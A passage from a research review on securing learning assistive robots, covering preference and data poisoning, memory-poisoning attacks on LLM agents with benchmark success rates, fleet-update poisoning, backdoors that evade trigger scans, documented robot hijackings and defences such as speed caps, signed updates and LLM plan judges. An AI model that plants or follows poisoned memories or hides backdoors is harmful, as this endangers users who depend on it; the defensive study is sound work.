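$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two attempts. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Training first fits the scores to the recorded choices, then searches for a policy that scores well. Enough false choices in favour of fast approaches would make speed itself raise an attempt's score.

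*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack by the number of false comparisons the attacker must add to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of the target. It assumes that the attacker knows the environment fully and can construct comparisons with whatever differences the attack needs, so the results describe a very capable attacker.

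Nika and colleagues also compare two training methods. One learns scores from the comparisons and then trains the policy, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons directly. Their results suggest that DPO kept the model closer to its original behaviour when the attacker's target was far from that behaviour.

An attacker might instead reverse choices that people have already made. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can reverse a limited number of these choices and knows how the model represents each attempt. It proves two conditions under which no attack within that limit can succeed. A manufacturer could rely on this proof only if it knew that its own data met such a condition. The paper's experiments used synthetic and real preference data, not robots.

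### Memory poisoning from writing to use

A poisoned entry in a robot's long-term memory could give it a false user preference, object location or safety rule, according to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026). Li and colleagues say the robot could then behave unsafely again and again. The best measurements of such attacks, however, come from text agents, which use language models to handle files, email and other digital tasks.

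A memory attack succeeds only if the agent writes the false content to memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only place text where the agent will read it, and cannot access the memory directly or pose as the user.

The agent may store the text because it contains a command to do so, or because the agent's standing instructions are to keep useful information. It may also include the text in a summary of a long session, or build it into a reusable procedure after completing a task. For the home arm, the text could be an obvious command, such as "remember that this user likes fast feeding". It could also be a care leaflet that contains no command but falsely gives 0.60 m/s as the normal feeding speed, which the agent could store as useful information.

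Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench with 3,240 attack cases. In each case, the agent reads the hostile text during a task, and the researchers check whether it has stored the instruction. A new session then asks about a related subject, and they check whether the agent follows what it stored. They report the second rate only for cases where the first step worked. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the whole attack succeeded:

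| Hostile text | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw stored and later followed it | HERMES stored it | HERMES stored and later followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until it enters a summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
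| False but useful-looking fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Both agents used the same language model, so the large gap between them comes from their design. HERMES stores information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it searches for them. HERMES's design is more convenient for a care robot, because users don't want to repeat their preferences at every meal, but it is also much easier to poison.

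The later question always concerned a subject related to the poisoned entry, so the table does not give the chance that an attack will affect any given session. In some cases, the agent received the hostile text directly, labelled as outside data, instead of finding it with its own tools. The best prompt-injection filter tested caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information.

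### What one false memory does over many tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted a single piece of hostile text into something an agent read during its first task, then followed that text through a long series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. They tested five memory systems, with 93 series of tasks that each stayed within one of these areas. They used a second language model to improve the hostile wording through trial runs on each memory system.

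| Memory system | Stored at least part of the improved text | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Followed it, share of later tasks | Followed the original text, share of later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

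These percentages are not directly comparable with MPBench's, because they cover all later tasks in a series instead of one related question. They show that storing a false memory is often easier than getting the system to retrieve it. Graphiti kept some of the improved text in every run but retrieved it in less than a third of later tasks. In one banking run with the original text, it had stored the text word for word, but its search returned other facts instead.

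The agent could also copy a false instruction by retrieving it, following it and storing a record of having done so. That record would look like a precedent the next time. With A-MEM, about 40% of poisoned retrievals included such copies with the original text, and 63% with the improved text. A carer who deleted the first entry might leave its copies in memory.

The attack was weaker when the memory was already full of legitimate conversations. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations and then mixed tasks from all four areas, agents followed the hostile text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and those using Letta never did. But agents using Memora still followed it at least once in 45.2% of runs. A single success may be a nuisance when the task is sorting email, but it could be far more serious if the false memory concerned a dose of medicine.

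*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats sharing and recovery as further stages of the problem. In one study it describes, an agent built new skills from older ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

A robot can also store false memories when its user is honest. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had. If the home arm's user said, "I think the blue bottle is the evening one," the arm might store "blue bottle: evening tablets" and act on it for months.

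### Updates that spread through a fleet

A hostile correction does more damage if the maker collects it and uses it to train everyone's robot. *SOP* (2026) describes a working system that shares corrections this way. Its robots fold cloth, assemble boxes and restock shelves, and people take over when something goes wrong. The robots upload their attempts and the human interventions to a central server. New versions of the shared policy usually reach them within seconds to tens of seconds, and each robot switches over at a safe point, such as between attempts. A company that reviewed updates only once a day would usually catch a harmful one long after the robots had started using it.

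*SOP* measures how well the robots learn, not how they respond to an attack, but its design suggests where an attacker might gain influence. For each task, the server mixes new data from the fleet with older demonstrations. The share of new data is

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha L_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha L_{\text{new}}}+e^{L_{\text{old}}}}$$

and the system keeps it between 20% and 80%. $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ measure how badly the current policy fits the new and old data, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1 to favour new data. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 2 and both losses at 0.5, new data make up 62% of the samples. If the loss on new data rises to 1.0, their share reaches the 80% limit.

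This makes sense for honest corrections, because the policy has most to learn where it fits the data worst. But hostile corrections that contradict the policy would also fit badly, so the system might sample them more often. The older demonstrations would then supply only 20% of the samples. In the speed example, a hostile share of 80% would bring the long-run average to 0.52 m/s. An attacker would rarely control all the new data, but could come closest on an uncommon task, where few robots contribute data. *SOP* gives every task equal weight in training, no matter how little data the task has.

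The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is open to a different attack because it relies on operators to mark attempts honestly. A dishonest operator could mark a dangerous attempt as a success, making it an example for the whole fleet to learn from.

A false "failure" would have a subtler effect, because the software would give extra weight to similar stretches of successful attempts, typically ten of them. The operator could use this to make the policy train more on some movements at the expense of others, but not to introduce a new movement. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this weighting lowered the success rate on phone packaging from 86.7% to 64.2%.

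The system tolerates accidental faults. During a run with 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, and the rest of the fleet kept working. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted, the new program discarded any movement the server had computed for the old one. Otherwise, training could have paired a movement with the wrong camera image without anyone noticing. These checks establish which program a piece of data belongs to, but they would not reveal that an operator had lied about whether the attempt succeeded.

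If all 96 robots contributed equally, one hostile robot would supply about 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues hijacked a policy by poisoning that share of its demonstrations, but their best result also required control of the training. An attack by one robot is therefore plausible but unproven.

Other fleets might use federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends changes to the model instead of recordings. This keeps video of the user's bedroom in her flat, but it prevents the maker from checking the recordings for signs of poisoning. *SoK* (2025) benchmarks poisoning attacks on federated learning and the defences against them. Margiotta and colleagues note that a central server may have clean data the attackers can't reach, which would reduce the attackers' share, as *SOP*'s older demonstrations do.

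Removing the attacker from the fleet would not by itself repair the policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps only a rolling window of successful attempts, so the poisoned recordings would eventually drop out of the training data. But by then, other robots might have repeated the harmful movement, and honest operators who saw only that the phone was in its box might have marked those attempts as successes too.

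## From a hacked machine to a harmed user

An intruder who controls a robot can harm someone only if the robot is capable of something dangerous at that moment and a person is in its way or needs its help. Even then, somebody may step in before any harm is done. The table gives five routes from an attack to a harmed user, illustrated with invented cases.

| Route | Assistive case | What else must be true |
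|---|---|---|
| Dangerous contact or movement | The home arm drives a fork into its user's cheek | She is within reach, the arm can move hard enough to injure her, and no independent limit intervenes |
| Help withheld | The arm doesn't fetch an evening tablet | The dose matters at that hour, and nobody else notices or can bring it |
| A stop that fails | An exoskeleton keeps bending a man's knee after he presses "stop" | The stop signal passes through something the attacker controls, and he has no other way to cut the power |
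| Spying in private rooms | A companion robot films a man while a carer washes him | The camera faces him, and the pictures reach someone who shouldn't see them |
| Deception or intimidation | A voice assistant tells a woman with dementia that she has already taken her tablets | She believes it, cannot check, and nobody corrects it |

### How hard an arm can hit

A moving arm carries kinetic energy:

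$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed and $m$ is its effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact in the direction of the blow. With an effective mass of 10 kg, an arm has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s and 5 joules at 1 m/s. Quadrupling the speed multiplies the energy by sixteen, so an attacker who can change only the speed setting can make an arm much more dangerous. The ten hostile corrections that raised the home arm's speed from 0.20 to 0.36 m/s would more than triple its energy.

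The person's body absorbs less of this energy if it can move away. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for soft tissue. When the tissue is most compressed, it stores

$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

where $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot and $m_H$ that of the body part. Suppose the 10 kg arm hits a head with an effective mass of 5 kg at 1 m/s. If the head can recoil, the tissue takes up about 1.7 of the 5 joules. If a headrest holds the head in place, it behaves like a much heavier object, and the tissue takes up nearly all 5.

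This calculation assumes that the arm stops pushing after impact. That may be roughly true in an accident, if the arm detects the contact and cuts its power. But an attacker can keep the motors running, so even an arm that started very slowly could crush a hand against an armrest.

Energy also doesn't show how widely the force is spread. A force of 10 newtons over 5 square centimetres of padded plastic gives a pressure of 2 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through fork tines with a total area of 0.1 square centimetres gives 100. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for contact between people and industrial robots, therefore limits both force and pressure. It also sets separate limits for each part of the body, because some parts tolerate much less than others.

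The specification forbids sharp shapes on a robot's surface, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* cites earlier work that classed a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp. A feeding arm could hardly meet this rule because it has to hold a fork.

According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits draw on tests of 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, in which researchers measured when slow, sustained pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, finds that the specification defines brief and sustained contact inconsistently. One definition depends on whether the body part can recoil, while the thresholds depend on how long the force lasts. If a robot briefly strikes a forearm strapped to an armrest, the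 choice of definition could double the force an engineer considers acceptable.

These are limits on pain, which normally begins before injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the specification's limits, but very few participants had even minor bruising after reaching the most pain they could bear. A robot that stays within the limits may therefore hurt a healthy adult but probably won't injure one. There is much less evidence for frail users. For example, *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 people, all adult men.

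### Why the same attack is worse for some users

*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) notes that patients are often strapped to the robot and that illness can change how they feel pain or restrict how they move. If the home arm's user has no feeling in her legs, she might not notice the arm pressing a hot bowl into her thigh. A safety limit based on when healthy people feel pain doesn't account for an hour of unnoticed pressure.

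Being close to the robot and unable to move away also makes an injury more likely. Suppose an attacker causes one dangerous movement at a random time. A factory worker who is within reach 5% of the time and dodges nine such movements out of ten has a 0.5% chance of being hit. The home arm's user is within reach whenever she is in her wheelchair, and if she can avoid only one movement in ten, her chance is 90%. These figures are invented, but they show how the same attack could be 180 times as likely to hit her.

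A capable operator can sometimes compensate for an attack. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery, while students used it to move rubber blocks. When the researchers altered the students' commands, even fully inverting the robot's arms, the students adjusted within about 1.5 seconds. The students knew an attack might come and had full use of their hands. The home arm's user has neither advantage, and someone with impaired speech may also be unable to call for help or give a command the robot recognises. A person with dementia may not realise that anything is wrong, or others may not believe them.

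Some features of assistive robots reduce the risk. Feeding arms can be light and slow, and a carer is often nearby. A person who uses the same arm three times a day may also notice a change that a visiting technician would miss.

### Medicine that does not arrive

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hundreds of hospitals, calling lifts and opening doors. The *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) from Cynerio, a company that sells security for hospital devices, describes five flaws in the server that directs the robots. A Cynerio researcher noticed odd network traffic from a lift at a customer's hospital and traced it to the server. The server accepted whatever a user's web browser sent without checking it, so people without a valid login could make themselves administrators or send commands directly to the robots.

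Those commands could set a robot's speed, cancel its tasks, open its medicine drawers and switch off the laser it uses to navigate. The first hospital's robots were not connected to the internet, but Cynerio found several other hospitals whose robots were, and concluded it could control them from its laboratory.

Cynerio looked through robots' cameras and sent them commands. It did not carry out most of the harmful actions it lists, such as interfering with medicine deliveries, blocking lifts or using the robots' voices to harass patients, because that would have been dangerous. There is good evidence for the flaws, however. *ICS Advisory* (HC3, 2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, reports that Aethon acknowledged they affected all server versions before 24. *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022) reports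 a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they could give an attacker full control of the robots' functions. Aethon fixed the flaws before Cynerio published its findings.

If a TUG failed to arrive, a nurse could usually carry the medicine instead. A patient would be harmed only if the drug was urgent and staff noticed the delay too late. In a private flat, there may be no nurse. An attacker could also withhold help with ransomware, which locks a machine until the owner pays. *Securing the Future* (Afroze, Tu and Hei, 2024) reports that researchers have demonstrated ransomware on a NAO humanoid robot. A company could leave a locked robot switched off while it decided what to do, but the home arm's user needs the arm to eat and would have to decide before her next meal.

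### When stopping is the attack

Bonaci and colleagues found that the Raven II accepted commands from any sender on its network. By sending messages that appeared newer than the surgeon's, they made the robot ignore the surgeon's commands and follow theirs. They also exploited a safety function that halts the robot if it receives a command to move too fast or into a forbidden area. A single such command triggered an emergency stop. Repeating it kept the operator from resetting the robot, which in a real operation would have left the patient with an unfinished procedure.

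No patient took part in these experiments, but the same problem could arise in other kinds of care. The following examples are inferred from how the machines work, not from tests. A hoist lifting a man out of bed should hold him in place when it stops, because releasing its brake would drop him. If he is alone, he will hang there until someone comes. A woman walking in an exoskeleton has one foot off the ground for part of every step. If the motors stop providing force, her standing leg may fold, and if the joints lock, she cannot bring the other foot forward to catch herself. The home arm could stop with a fork in its user's mouth. A stop may also harm someone waiting for medicine, even if the machine makes no dangerous movement.

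A designer could choose a different response for each situation. The home arm could back away slowly, the hoist could have a hand-operated lowering control, and the exoskeleton could finish the step before locking. But backing away and finishing a step both depend on sensors and software, which an attacker may have compromised. Withdrawing the fork is safe only if the arm's estimate of the mouth's position is correct. Cutting the power is harder to subvert, but it can leave the user in a worse position.

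A monitor that stops the robot when it detects an attack has to avoid false alarms for the same reason. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added false data to recordings from a physical Raven II and tested how small a deviation a monitor could detect. The monitor made 15,850 decisions an hour. If it were wrong once in 10,000 decisions on normal data, it would raise one or two false alarms an hour, and stopping each time could do more harm than a rare attack.

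The monitor could detect a sudden deviation well below one millimetre, the largest error that the researchers consider clinically acceptable, but could miss the same deviation if it built up gradually. By their calculation, a monitor that examines about a quarter of a second at a time cannot detect a joint drifting by less than about 0.77 degrees per second. At 0.7 degrees per second, the joint would be 7 degrees out of place after ten seconds. The researchers propose a second check about once an hour, which could reveal a slow drift but would come too late to stop a ten-second attack.

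### Strangers in the living room

The clearest recorded attacks on users involve spying and intimidation. In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several American homes (ABC News, *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs*, 2024). Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like a broken radio signal from his robot and saw in the app that a stranger was using the robot's camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began moving again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son.

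On the same day, an intruder used a vacuum to chase the owner's dog around a home in Los Angeles and shout abuse. Five days later, someone shouted racial slurs through a vacuum at its owner in El Paso until he unplugged it. ABC News reported no bodily injury in any of the three homes. The number of affected robots is unknown.

Ecovacs told Swenson that the intruder had probably used a password stolen from another website. A stolen password would not fully explain the attack, because a four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the camera and remote control. Security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown in December 2023 that only the app checked the PIN, so an attacker could bypass it. Ecovacs said it had since fixed the flaw, but Giese said the fix was insufficient. The intruder may have combined a stolen password with the PIN flaw, but this remains unconfirmed.

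Swenson was glad the intruders had made so much noise, because quiet ones could have watched his youngest children, who showered in a bathroom on the same floor as the robot. Intruders could also remotely switch off the warning sound meant to play when someone was viewing the camera. *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera* (Fell, 2024) describes how reporters silently photographed a consenting Ecovacs owner without entering the building.

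An attacker might also steal pictures that a company has already collected. Ecovacs gathers photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI models, according to *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company describes these customers as "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme. A learning robot may need such recordings to improve, but keeping them means one intrusion can expose more private moments.

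Swenson took his vacuum to the garage and never switched it on again. The home arm's user would lose her independence at meals if she did the same, so she might keep using the arm even if she suspected that someone was watching her through it.

Fear and distress can count as harm even without an injury. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) explains that the international standards bodies removed the word "physical" from their definition of harm, partly to cover unreasonable psychological stress. The paper also warns that people may become dependent on robots, be deceived by them or trust them too much. An intruder who speaks calmly through a robot could do more damage than one who shouts abuse, because the owner may not realise that anything is wrong. For example, a woman with dementia would have no reason to doubt a calm voice telling her that she has already taken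 her tablets. TechSpot describes a similar case with an altered Eiliko robot, but it involved only a reporter who was testing the robot.

### What has happened to users so far

| Kind of evidence | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that affected users | Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Intruders controlled robots and shouted abuse in at least three homes |
| Demonstration on hospital robots | Aethon TUG, 2022 | Cynerio viewed cameras and sent commands, but did not attempt most of the harmful actions |
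| Laboratory demonstration | Raven II, 2015 | Researchers overrode the operator and blocked the robot from restarting |
| Test on recorded data | Raven II, 2026 | Researchers added false readings to recordings, without moving a robot |
| Inferred hazard | Hoists and exoskeletons that stop at the wrong moment | No test or incident found |

The planner attack on a toy hand is a laboratory demonstration. The exoskeleton motor reversal is a hazard that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues inferred from code, and the safety ratings in the public robot flaw database also describe inferred hazards.

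A non-exhaustive news search found no confirmed case of a person injured by a malicious attack on a learning or assistive robot. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026), a Slovak article, describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. The article leaves open who or what was to blame. The G1 has known security flaws, so an attack is possible, but a programming error or an operator's mistake could also make a robot kick someone. Robots have injured people without any attacker for decades. Afroze and colleagues date the first recorded death caused by an industrial robot to 1979.

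The lack of a confirmed injury is weak evidence that assistive robots are safe, though it suggests that such attacks are rare or have mostly been harmless so far. Few people yet live with a learning robot arm, and an attack that made one drop a cup or strike its user could look like an ordinary fault. To tell the difference, investigators would need reliable records of who sent each command, and a court deciding liability might need them too. An Ecovacs employee repeatedly told Swenson that he should have had a video, even though he had seen the intruder's access in his app. The home arm's user could not have picked up a phone to film one.

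## Technical safeguards for motion, updates and learning

A stolen login, a printed adversarial patch, a poisoned dataset and a false memory could each make the home robot arm move dangerously. A limit on movement that neither the learned policy nor commands sent over the network can change would help against all four. But the arm could still take a wrong action within that limit, so its messages, software and learning also need protection.

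### Limits that the model cannot change

Suppose a small controller with its own processor sits between the home arm's policy and its motors. The policy requests a velocity $\mathbf{v}$ for the fork, and the controller passes on

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{allowed}} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{0.25}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ is the requested speed. A request for 0.20 m/s passes unchanged. If the policy requests 0.60 m/s, the arm moves in the same direction at 0.25 m/s. With an effective mass of 10 kg, this cuts its kinetic energy from 1.8 joules to about 0.3. The ten hostile corrections that raised the stored speed to 0.36 m/s would also get the attacker only 0.25 m/s.

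The formula is simple, but preventing an attacker from changing the 0.25 limit is harder. The controller should take its own readings from the joints, brake if the arm still exceeds the limit, and ignore any settings sent over the network. A therapist should have to turn a key on the arm to change the limit. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm is less well protected because its emergency stop depends on the laptop that runs the rest of the system.

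A robot arm needs a force limit as well as a speed cap, because a slow arm can still crush a hand against an armrest. A workspace limit could keep a feeding robot's fork away from the user's eyes. If engineers define the forbidden space relative to the wheelchair, the controller needs only the joint angles to enforce it. A boundary that followed the user's head would fit better, but it would rely on a camera that a printed patch can fool, so the wheelchair-based boundary is safer in most cases.

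Software rules can add finer limits with little delay. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) describes checks that block a robot's movement under chosen conditions, such as when it detects a certain object. Ten of these checks added about 5 milliseconds. As with the camera, however, a rule about an object does nothing if the robot fails to recognise it.

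| Attack on the home arm | What the 0.25 m/s cap does | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fast swing at the user | Slows it to 0.25 m/s | A force limit |
| Slow, hard pressure on her hand | Nothing | A force limit |
| A gentle approach to her eye | Gives her slightly more time to turn away | A workspace limit |
| The wrong medicine, delivered gently | Nothing | A dispenser that releases only the dose now due |
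| Refusal to move at lunchtime | Nothing | A carer or another way to eat |
| Filming in the bedroom | Nothing | A shutter over the camera |

A robot arm can deliver the wrong medicine while keeping every movement slow, light and inside the permitted space. The backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted in industrial arms also stayed within such limits. A locked dispenser filled by a pharmacist would protect the user from getting the wrong medicine better than any limit on motion.

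The cap makes her wait only slightly longer. Reaching one metre to a shelf takes 4 seconds at 0.25 m/s, compared with 1.7 seconds at 0.60 m/s. The maker could allow higher speeds when she is out of reach, but the controller would then need trustworthy data on her position.

### Authenticated messages

Many of the takeovers through wireless links and internal networks worked because the robot accepted commands from anyone. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes ROS 2's optional security features, which address this problem. Each program holds a secret key and a certificate that proves its identity. A signed file lists the channels the program may read or write, and each message carries a code that nobody without the key can forge. Even with these features on, a program with missing security files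 can still run unless the developer also chooses strict mode.

Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, tested strict mode combined with a separate network on a Unitree Go2 Pro robot dog. An attacker on the same outside Wi-Fi, without valid credentials, tried to send movement commands, read the robot's channels, find it with a network scan, connect to its address and alter its security files. All the attempts failed, and the robot stayed still until an authorised computer sent it a movement command.

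The protection raised the average load on the robot's added computer from 31% to 40%, and the peak from 65% to 89%, leaving little spare capacity for a computationally demanding policy on the same machine. Mejía and colleagues did not test stolen credentials or network overload attacks. They put all the robot's programs in one security group, so an attacker who took over the camera program might gain permissions meant for another program.

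Authentication also adds delay. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that ROS 2's security features made messages take 1.55 times as long on average as unprotected ones. A virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between computers, raised this to 3.06 times, and the combined measures to 4.19 times. If an unprotected message took one millisecond, the combined measures would add about three. This hardly matters to a policy that produces a few outputs a second, but a motor controller that runs a thousand times a second has only one millisecond per cycle, so it should get its joint readings over a direct wire.

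Message authentication blocks commands from unknown senders, but it doesn't block commands from a trusted device that an attacker controls. Laflamme and Peng reached vulnerable code in the Go2 by altering actions stored on a phone, and a genuine app could send such actions with valid credentials. Certificates must also be renewed before they expire. If one expired on a Sunday, the home arm's user could go without lunch until someone renewed it.

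### Separate networks

A separate network stops a hijacked smart plug or a visitor's laptop from contacting the robot. In Mejía and colleagues' design, a small computer runs a private Wi-Fi network for the robot and is the robot's only connection to the household network. An attacker who scanned the household network could not see the robot.

Setting this up took expert work, because the team had to build the software for a Wi-Fi adapter by hand and adjust how the computer routed traffic. A carer cannot be expected to do that, so a manufacturer would have to deliver the arm with its private network already working. That network must still allow connections from the user's phone and the cloud server that runs her policy, and each connection gives an attacker a possible way in. Separating the network would also not have protected against the Shark vacuum flaw, because the vacuums themselves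 connected to the cloud service an attacker could misuse.

### Signed software and models

A digital signature lets a robot check that an update came from its maker and that nobody has changed it since. The maker's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The robot recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing one number in a model of several billion changes the fingerprint, so the robot rejects the file. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no such protection on the exoskeleton's updates or on the window cleaner. Without a signature check, an attacker might replace the software that enforces a speed limit.

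A signature doesn't show how a model will behave, so if the maker unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, the robot will install it. An attacker may also offer the robot an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. Robots usually block this by refusing older versions, but the maker may need to restore one when an update goes wrong. One solution is a signed, dated list of the versions that are currently safe to install.

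Learning complicates software signing because the maker cannot sign in advance what a robot arm will learn in the user's flat. The arm could keep the maker's model unchanged and store learned settings and memories separately, with a record of each change. The maker must also guard its signing key for as long as people use the arm. If the company closes, users may have no way to get a software fix that the arm will accept.

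### Access recovery for users and carers

Strong logins keep out former carers and people with stolen passwords, but they can also lock out the user if her phone breaks, her voice changes or the only carer who knows the password leaves. Marchang and Di Nuovo (2022), in *Assistive Multimodal Robotic System (AMRSys)*, propose checking identity continuously by several methods. Because frequent prompts make a robot harder to use, they call for a system that balances security and ease of use according to the type of data and the user's preferences. They also ask who should approve remote users and limit their rights.

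For the home arm, a carer's login could allow feeding but not changes to medicine settings, and it could expire when the carer's contract ends. Recovery could require approval from two of three people, such as the user, her daughter and her therapist. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each person's account in a year, and each person is unavailable 20% of the time:

| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker gains enough accounts in a year | Chance that too few people are available |
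|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |

These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the three people are independent, which is false for a family that shares passwords. In this example, requiring two people makes the attack about twenty times less likely but an immediate lockout thirteen times more likely.

Designers could avoid much of this problem by never locking the arm's basic functions. A switch on the wheelchair could make the arm stop, back away or feed at the default speed without a login. A helpline that restores access also needs care, because an attacker can call and claim to be a worried relative.

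### A gate for learning

A robot that learns immediately from every correction gives an attacker immediate influence. A gate puts several checks between new data and the policy that moves the arm:

1. Record the source. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, stores who created each memory, the channel it came through, how far the system trusted the writer at the time, and every later change. The home arm could keep the same details for corrections. A record made with a stolen login will name the wrong person, but it will still show which entries to remove together.

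2. Hold new data apart. Dash and colleagues recommend that agents not treat outside content as equal to what an authenticated user says, and that they quarantine entries from untrusted sources. A care leaflet should not change the arm's feeding speed just because the arm has read it.

3. Screen the data. Software can reject impossible values and limit how much any one account contributes. It should compare a learned setting with the last version a person approved, because comparing it only with yesterday's value would let many small changes through.

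4. Train a copy. The arm keeps using its old policy while the new one learns from the accepted data. If training goes wrong, the user's next meal is unaffected.

5. Test the copy against fixed safety cases. These might include a turned head, a cough, a hand in the way and two similar medicine bottles. The training process must not be able to change the cases or the pass mark.

6. Release it in stages. Suppose a bad update causes a noticeable mistake on 5% of robots in its first week. A trial on ten robots would reveal it about 40% of the time, and a trial on 100 would do so more than 99% of the time. Starting with ten still makes sense, since fewer people are exposed if the mistake is serious.

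7. Keep a version to return to. It must include the settings and memories as well as the model, or the restored arm may read the same false entry again. The records from the first step show which honest corrections the maker can put back.

The gate slows the robot's learning, so SOP, the fleet system that updates its robots within seconds, would lose much of its advantage. Delay can also prolong a user's discomfort. If the fork hurts her cheek, she needs the arm to change now, not after next week's tests. Requests to move more slowly or stay further away could take effect at once, while requests to move faster or come closer would wait for approval. A minimum speed would stop an attacker from using this exception to prolong a meal for hours.

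A robot's detailed records include a history of what its user eats and who visits. The maker should store only what it needs to trace and reverse a change, although EU machinery law sets its own rules for some records.

### What clean tests can and cannot find

If 300 random tests produce no dangerous movement, the true rate of dangerous movements under those conditions is probably below 1%. But such tests say little about a backdoor, because they rarely include its trigger. If the trigger has a chance $p$ of appearing in any one test, all $N$ tests miss it with probability

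$$(1-p)^N$$

With a trigger that appears once in 100,000 tests, 1,000 tests miss it 99% of the time.

Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a method that uses optimisation to search for situations in which a robot's controller behaves incorrectly. Formal verification goes further and can prove mathematically that a controller meets a stated requirement, but it takes a lot of computing. It is much more realistic to prove that the small speed controller never passes on a speed above 0.25 m/s than that a large VLA model always picks the right bottle.

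Other tools look for the trigger itself. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that many of these tools are designed to find one trigger with an unusually strong link to one harmful output. Their MuTRAP planner backdoor spreads that link across several triggers, which makes it harder to find. A scan that finds nothing is therefore useful evidence, but weaker than a list of everyone who supplied the model and its data.

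### PROTEA's checks on a robot's plans

Since tests may miss a backdoor, a separate program can check each plan before the robot carries it out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then examines the plan one action at a time. After each action it accepts, a second call to a language model updates the description, so the judge can account for earlier actions. This matters when a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away, since neither action looks harmful alone.

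The team started with 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful actions among harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge receives the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful.

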